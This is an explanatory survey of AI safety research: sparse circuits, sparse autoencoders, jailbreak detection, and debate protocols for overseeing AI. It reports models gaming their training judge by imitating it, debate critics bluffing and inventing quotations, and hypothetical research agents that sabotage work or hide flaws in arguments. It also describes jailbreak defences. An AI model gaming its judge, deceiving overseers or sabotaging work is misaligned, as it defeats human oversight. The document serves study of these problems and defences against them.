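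After each ordinary training step, the algorithm sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually during training, from all of the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This enforces a hard limit on nonzero weights without a penalty in the loss. It also lets the team add neurons without adding connections, which gives the model more room to represent features separately. The team limited activations too, but only mildly, allowing about 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

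The models learned to predict Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was to close quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other components, and the connections between them) that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

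The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 components and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. Freezing the rest of the network hardly affected performance on these tasks, whereas removing the circuits severely damaged it.

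Another circuit provides better evidence of real understanding, because the team used it to predict the model's mistakes. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average means that one list is inside another. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the team predicted that the model would get a long enough nested list wrong, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused mistakes. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes on long lists too, which suggests that they use a similar method.

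A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Increasing the model's size improves both, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team thinks weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

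The approach has not fully answered Bricken and colleagues either. In the circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across several components that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that far wider models might fix this, or that a little superposition may be useful. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

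Researchers may be able to get around this inefficiency by using a sparse model to explain a dense one. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the wrong mark. The results are preliminary, but the team hopes to train bridged models on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception.

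### Sparse autoencoders and the shrinkage flaw

The bridges resemble sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Anthropic had turned to in 2023 after giving up on sparse models. An SAE writes the model's activations x at some layer as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, meaning its pattern across the neurons, scaled to length 1. Each f is that feature's activation, which is zero if the feature is absent, and b is a constant. The SAE's encoder computes the f's from x, and its decoder then adds up the directions to produce a reconstruction, x̂. There are usually far more directions than neurons. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, after training on 8 billion examples of the layer's activations.

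With that many directions, there are endless ways to write the same x as a sum. The SAE needs a reason to use only a few directions at a time, and the loss provides it:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, here an L1 penalty. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, known as L0, but a tiny change in a weight usually leaves that number the same, so training has no slope to follow. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the activations, which has a slope and falls as features switch off.

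Unfortunately, the sum also falls when an active feature gets weaker. Take an SAE with a single feature whose true size is 1, and set λ to 0.4. If the SAE gives the feature an activation of f, the loss is

(1 − f)² + 0.4f

The correct answer, f = 1, has no error but a penalty of 0.4. With f = 0.8, the error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total of 0.36. This is the lowest possible total, because the slope, −2(1 − f) + 0.4, is zero there. The SAE's value for the feature is therefore 20% too low, even though it could have reconstructed x perfectly.

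Researchers call this shrinkage. In this example, the best activation is always the true size minus λ/2, so a feature of size 0.2 or less disappears. Raising λ to get a sparser result makes the shrinkage worse. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty can also lead the SAE to learn worse directions, so scaling the activations back up afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem.

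### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

Their remedy, the gated SAE, splits the encoder's work in two. One part detects which features are present, and the other estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so the second can give the true strength, which is 1 in the example above. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features to reconstruct the activations equally well. Each training update takes up to 50% more computation.

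*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), from much of the same Google DeepMind team, introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each feature a threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active features. In the example, the penalty is 0.4 for any activation above the threshold, so shrinking the activation from 1 to 0.8 doesn't reduce the penalty and adds an error of 0.04.

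This means penalising L0 directly, which was thought to be impossible because L0 has no slope. Moving the threshold slightly doesn't affect the loss for most inputs, but it changes the average loss over many inputs because a few activations always lie close to the threshold. The training method uses those activations to estimate the slope of that average. On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs with the same number of active features, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs.

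TopK SAEs, which OpenAI adapted from earlier work, keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. Because k fixes the number of active features, the loss needs only a reconstruction term and no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) used this design to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. It also reduced the number of features that stopped activating during training, from up to 90% in large SAEs to 7% in the paper's largest.

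Researchers found ways to keep the sparsity while removing the L1 penalty or limiting it to places where it does little harm. Shrinkage, the reason they gave in 2024, still influences design choices. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studies how language models reason, uses TopK specifically to avoid it.

Fixing shrinkage still left the reconstructions incomplete. When the OpenAI team replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation. Whatever the SAE leaves out affects the model's predictions, and it might matter to someone checking the model for danger.

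### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. Such a "dense" probe can use every activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to pick out the concepts that matter and therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts.

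There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar set came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. It also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set well. Those that used about 20 features fitted it and did well in validation, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

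The team tested whether its SAEs caused the gap. The SAEs had been trained mostly on ordinary text, so the team trained them further on conversations, which closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations rather than on the original activations. On the unfamiliar set, this probe scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the originals, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained SAE. The SAEs were evidently discarding some information about harmful intent.

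The result doesn't show why the sparse probes did worse. The SAEs may have missed important features or learned blurred versions of them. Harmful intent may also be too complicated to express with a few features, however good the SAE. The test covered one task and mainly one model, and the dense probe's score was already almost as high as it could be. But a dense probe takes far less compute than an SAE, and it did better on the kind of data where the SAE was expected to have an advantage. The result contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

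### SAE scores on random networks

A more basic worry is that the usual measures of SAE quality may measure the wrong thing. Researchers can't inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so they ask a language model to describe each feature from text that activates it. They then score each description by whether a language model can use it to recognise where else the feature is active.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing their weights with random numbers. In many settings, SAEs trained on the random networks scored about as well as SAEs trained on the original ones, both for their descriptions and for the accuracy of their reconstructions. The gap was clearer in the smallest models,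 which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

A likely reason is that text is itself sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may pass this structure along without computing anything interesting. An SAE can then find features such as "the word is 'apple'", which are easy to describe and score well. But Heap and colleagues did find that, in the trained networks only, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words or pieces of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

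SAEs trained on real models may therefore still find things that those models learned, but a high score doesn't prove it, and Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing the results with those from a random network. Neurons have also become a harder baseline for SAEs to beat. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features can, and using them doesn't require training an SAE.

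### Where SAEs have helped

SAEs had been useful even in Google DeepMind's experiment. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main test. That probably helped the dense probe, so the comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, although they cite another team that found similar errors by simpler means.

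Another way to improve an SAE is to train it on a narrower subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 models using only about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs accounted for 15–20% more of the variation in the activations than Google DeepMind's general-purpose SAEs. Some of their features were as specific as "infectious mononucleosis". An SAE trained on medicine has an obvious advantage on medical text, and the evidence consists largely of the sort of scores that Heap and colleagues distrust. Still, the results suggest that some failures of general SAEs come from spreading a limited number of features over too many subjects.

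The strongest positive result is the jailbreak defence from February 2026 that did fairly well against latent adversarial training. Assogba and colleagues wrapped each of a set of harmful requests in several known jailbreaks and compared the SAE features on the words of the request with and without the jailbreak. They used a statistical test to find the features that the jailbreaks consistently changed. When the model runs, the defence shifts those features back towards their values in the plain request, which the model would normally refuse.

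The closest comparison is a method that makes the same kind of correction to the raw activations, without an SAE. The SAE version balanced safety and usefulness better on all four models. Its advantage was particularly clear against attacks that were not used to choose the features. It learned from 2,020 pairs of prompts covering five jailbreaks, all of which wrap a request in a fixed template, but it also worked against attacks that rewrite the request entirely.

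So sparse features did better than raw activations on unfamiliar attacks, whereas in Google DeepMind's test they did worse on unfamiliar prompts. One plausible explanation is that a probe only reads the activations, and a weighted sum can pick out one concept without affecting the others. A defence that changes the activations does affect other concepts, so it has more to gain from separating them first. Even so, good results often required changing tens or hundreds of features, and no single feature controlled jailbreaks. Once the developer has chosen the features and the strength of the correction, the defence only adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations. The SAE helps to find those numbers but doesn't need to run in the finished system.

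### What the laboratories use in 2026

Google DeepMind still supplies SAEs to other researchers. Its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, introduced a collection covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, but noted that fundamental research on such tools remained a low priority. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, attribute the release to a surge of work using SAEs to study complex behaviour. The collection also includes transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate a layer's computation, whereas an SAE only describes the activations at one point.

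Anthropic uses SAEs to examine its own leading models. It experimented with SAE features as one of several practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), which covered problems such as sabotage and attempts to game the training. It did similar work on Claude Mythos Preview in April. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such features can give investigators an idea of what a model is doing when its behaviour is puzzling, one of the uses that Smith and colleagues still recommended after their negative result.

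## Why did debate stall, and do the newer versions fix the flaw?

Adversarial training needs a person or program to recognise the model's mistakes. That becomes a problem when an AI system's work, such as a very long proof or a large piece of software, is too complicated for people to check. Debate is a proposal for supervising such work. It stalled in 2020 because of a single flaw that lets a dishonest debater hide a mistake where nobody can find it. The newer versions fix only part of the problem, because they stop the dishonest debater from benefiting but also reject some honest arguments.

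### The 2018 game

In *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems receive a question and each chooses its own answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning, and one's gain is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

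In the paper's example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this last point, rather than everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali. This works if each debater reliably attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

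Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them, suggests how much a judge could gain. Suppose that the judge can take only a polynomial number of steps, such as n² for a problem of size n. A judge working alone can decide the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies evidence for the judge to check, the class grows to NP, which contains many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. With two debaters making perfect moves, the first one wins if

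there is a statement x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a statement x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. More turns bring harder problems within reach. With a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

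For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2³⁰, or about a billion. The first debater gives the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half, and so on. After 30 halvings a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some additions and one check instead of a billion. But the opponent has to know which half is wrong every time, and the theorem allows for this by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *AI safety via debate* offers the result only as an analogy, and says that real systems will not reach all of PSPACE.

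The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits, because language models could not yet argue well enough. The team trained a small network to recognise a digit from six bright pixels chosen at random, which it did 59.4% of the time, and used this network as the judge. The two debaters, both played by a search algorithm, saw the whole image and took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit, which it had to name in advance. With six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of games. With four, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest debater won 85.2% of games. When the dishonest debater did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

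The results are impressive for a judge that sees so little, but the game favors honesty more than real arguments do. A debater could choose which pixel to reveal but could not lie about it, whereas a debater using language can make false claims.

### The tricks that new rules could stop

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. Dishonest debaters kept finding new tricks, and the team changed the rules to block these tricks.

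Some debaters avoided precise answers and steered away from the weak parts of their case. The team introduced a fixed format in which each side states claims, the other side objects, and the next round is about one claim and the objection to it. Other debaters made an ambiguous statement early and later picked whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later cross-examine the copy, which has no record of the debate since then and so can't adjust its answer to fit. Debaters could also keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached a point the judge could decide. Under the new rules, a debater loses a small part of its score when it chooses the next topic.

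Probabilities needed a new scoring system. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead used a score that heavily punishes confident mistakes. With a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the debater gave to the actual outcome, the honest debater's average penalty is about 0.10 and the dishonest debater's is about 0.18.

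### One flaw in a thousand steps

No rule could stop a trick called the obfuscated argument. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake, and otherwise sees only correct steps.

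The judge would see the same thing if the argument were honest, because an honest debater may also need 1,000 steps and a dishonest opponent can also say there must be a mistake somewhere. Halving the argument, as in the prime-counting debate, doesn't help if neither debater knows which half to pick.

This is a problem only for fragile arguments, in which one wrong step ruins the conclusion. If a false conclusion would require mistakes in at least 100 of the 1,000 steps, ten random checks would find a mistake about 65% of the time, and a few dozen would almost certainly find one.

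Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify the false one could also factor the number, which is so hard that encryption depends on it. A judge could learn to distrust arguments about factors, so Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. They were more worried that debaters could construct similar arguments for all of the physics questions they had been studying.

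A debater can defend any answer, right or wrong, by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, arguing that the subclaim supports the answer, and then defending the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them. Honest arguments were hardly any easier to judge than these. Two of them had about 30 parts each, with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part to favour the honest side.

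Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw, which happens when the argument is short or robust. They thought such arguments could not justify many important decisions, and began to look at ways to trust what a model has learned from data instead.

### Mixed results from 2022 to 2024

The next experiments mostly tested a simpler question, whether a judge does better after hearing a debate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate difficult reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, but only when the debaters were skilled people and not GPT-4.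 Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results from AI debaters in 2024, again with a hidden text. In the same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate without a hidden text and found that judges did not consistently do better than when they answered alone.

One explanation is that debate had mainly served to get quotations from the hidden text to the judge. That is useful, but it differs from helping a judge follow reasoning that is too difficult for them. These experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal and stayed with the idea, thought most experiments since 2018 had been too small in various ways to detect the problem.

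### Prover-estimator debate

The doubly-efficient protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023 avoid obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument. This gives up debate's main attraction, that the judge sees only a small part of a very large argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to keep that advantage by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover makes the argument, and the estimator says how likely each part is to be true, without ever having to find the flaw.

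1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim and its probability.
5. At the bottom, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true.

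In each round the prover receives

reward = direction × (implied probability − stated probability) × round factor

and the estimator loses the same amount. The direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The stated probability is the one the estimator gave for the current claim, and the implied probability is what its numbers for the subclaims add up to. In the last round, the human verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) takes the place of the implied probability. The round factor grows as the debate goes on, so that an honest prover who catches the estimator late still comes out ahead. There is also a small payment at the start that depends on how well the prover's answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

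Take the 1,000-step argument again, as ten parts that each contain ten smaller parts of ten steps. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false but not where the flaw is. It gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each of the ten parts 90%, on the assumption that exactly one is flawed. These numbers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing. Whichever part the prover chooses, the estimator gives each of the smaller parts 99%, and then each step 99.9%. Suppose the prover says that 99.9% is too low. The judge finds the step correct 999 times in 1,000, and the prover gains 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. Once in 1,000 times the step is the flawed one, and the prover loses 0.999. Ignoring the round factor, the average is

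0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

so hiding the flaw earns the prover nothing.

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are correct and a dishonest estimator gives the same numbers. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, so the honest prover gains just 0.001. Telling this honest argument from the dishonest one would take on the order of 1,000 debates, which is about as much work for the judge as checking every step.

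The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being overturned. If an argument has ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to 10%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that is judged by the majority of studies, two-thirds of which find it effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to bring their share down to half, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, ρᵈ is 64 for ρ = 4 and 1,000 for ρ = 10.

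The paper proves that an honest prover can win with a stable argument made of claims the prover can answer. It also proves that a dishonest prover cannot gain on average against an estimator with comparable computing power, whether or not the prover's argument is stable. An earlier version defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

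The estimator could need far more computation than "comparable" suggests. The bound on its computation includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires knowing the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

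### Beth Barnes's objection

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. In Barnes's view, the problem had always been to tell a certain kind of honest argument from its dishonest imitation. Anyone can avoid the imitations by ignoring every argument that might be one, and the protocol does something close to that. It doesn't solve the examples from 2020, and it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct.

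Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the debate safety case, was less sure, and suggested that most people who knew about the problem would find the result significant. Before 2025 it was not obvious that an estimator with limited computing power could stop a dishonest prover from gaining any advantage. But Barnes is right about the original problem, as the two versions of the 1,000-step argument show. The protocol makes debate safer but does not make it useful for long, fragile arguments.

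How much this matters depends on how often true claims have only fragile arguments to support them. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters of 2020 had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the parts that rest on evidence.

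*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the protocol with a simpler one for the same class of problems. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims. The second either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to examine next. Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of the papers on some topic support a claim, when a majority do not. At least a quarter of the papers it listed as supporting the claim must then be wrong or misdescribed, so the second debater has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching the lie by picking one at random. If the first debater says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad paper could reverse the conclusion, and the second debater can win by pointing this out.

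The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that relies only on human verdicts, and assumes nothing about how people reach them, needs on the order of ρᵈ verdicts to find a flaw. All the theoretical work on debate so far has studied protocols of this kind, so better rules alone will not solve the problem of fragile arguments.

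### What a safety case needs besides debate

Even a perfect protocol would only produce a training signal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, led by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what else a developer would have to show. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by inventing results.

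The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, being good at the game makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The theory of debate is mainly about the second. The first needs some guarantee that training explored enough strategies, because an agent that never tries the winning strategy cannot learn it. To support the third, the developer would keep training the agent while it is in use. The fourth matters because in some settings a single dishonest answer could be disastrous, even if the agent answers 99% of questions honestly.

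*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* presents these as open problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism of safety cases for alignment. In established industries, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, but safety cases for AI have mostly tried to justify systems that are already built.

### Can debaters learn to play?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models decided whether the final subclaims were true. The estimator learned to give more accurate probabilities in each of up to 100 rounds of training, and the prover learned from its rewards every fifth round.

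Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour hardly changed. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and in a sample debate the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it had access to the passage. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

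Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not necessarily turn into something a model can learn. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The 1-billion-parameter prover got at most 20 updates and barely changed, which hardly tests the incentives. A model also can't play the game if it can't split a claim sensibly. The debates were shallow and included no obfuscated arguments, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol fixes the 2020 flaw.

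*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for the general point. Earlier theory mostly treated the judge as known to the debaters. Lechner and colleagues instead assume that the debaters have to learn how the judge decides, one verdict at a time, and count the wrong answers they give while learning. They prove that in some cases opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, while two debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most a fixed number of mistakes. These cases were specially constructed, and nobody knows how common such cases are in practice, but they show that a game can have an honest best strategy that its players cannot find.

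*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the most successful training run so far. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the model that wrote the solutions also played a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

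Without the critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text imitating the judge or the critic. Its rewards continued to rise while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

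The critic had to keep to a word limit, and the team tested limits of up to 150 words. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit also keeps the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Mathematics is also a favourable subject for debate, because the judge can sometimes work out the answer itself.

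### When does a critic help the judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined the judge's verdicts without training any models. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a second copy of it acted as a critic that agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see everything, so debate could not help just by revealing hidden text. The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution and there is no critic. The gain is in points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves, first without a critic and then with one.

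| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

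In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. The gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge simpler instructions. But the test is easy to run before anyone relies on debate.

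In the three successful pairs, later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. The judge reached the same one 94–99% of the time whether it saw the full debate or only the opening statements. This is probably because, once the critic has disagreed, further argument from either side gives a judge who checks the solution little new to check. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to judging finished answers. In training, Kenton and colleagues found that letting the first debater reply did help when they weakened the judge. However, the critic learned to bluff and invent quotations, and the first debater filled its replies with capital letters and accusations.

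### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested the worry in *AI safety via debate* that people may believe whatever they want to hear. The paper reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

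In the main experiment, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Debate therefore seems to help, but the debate group started about ten points lower and had more room to improve. Its final score was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident voters raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI safety via debate* had proposed majority votes as a remedy for biased judges. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

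AI judges mostly failed to improve. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Comparing these judges with people is not entirely fair, because most of the stronger models already knew the answers and had little to gain. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold true or false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Debate most needed to help judges that started with false beliefs, and in that group Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

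Errors like these may do more damage in debate training than in ordinary training. Suppose debaters would make d mistakes before learning the right answers from a perfect judge, but their actual judge gives k wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases the debaters' mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. A model that learns directly from labelled examples can keep its mistakes to about k, plus some smaller terms. With d = 10 and k = 100, the debaters would make on the order of 1,000 mistakes, compared with somewhat more than 100 for the model that learns from labels.

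## How did classifier guards become a main defence?

A classifier guard blocks some of what goes into or comes out of a model without changing the model itself, unlike adversarial training and debate, which train the model to behave better. Researchers long thought guards were a weak defence against anyone trying to get past them. But by July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had guards on public models, and Anthropic had released one model to the public only because it trusted the guard.

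### Why filters looked weak

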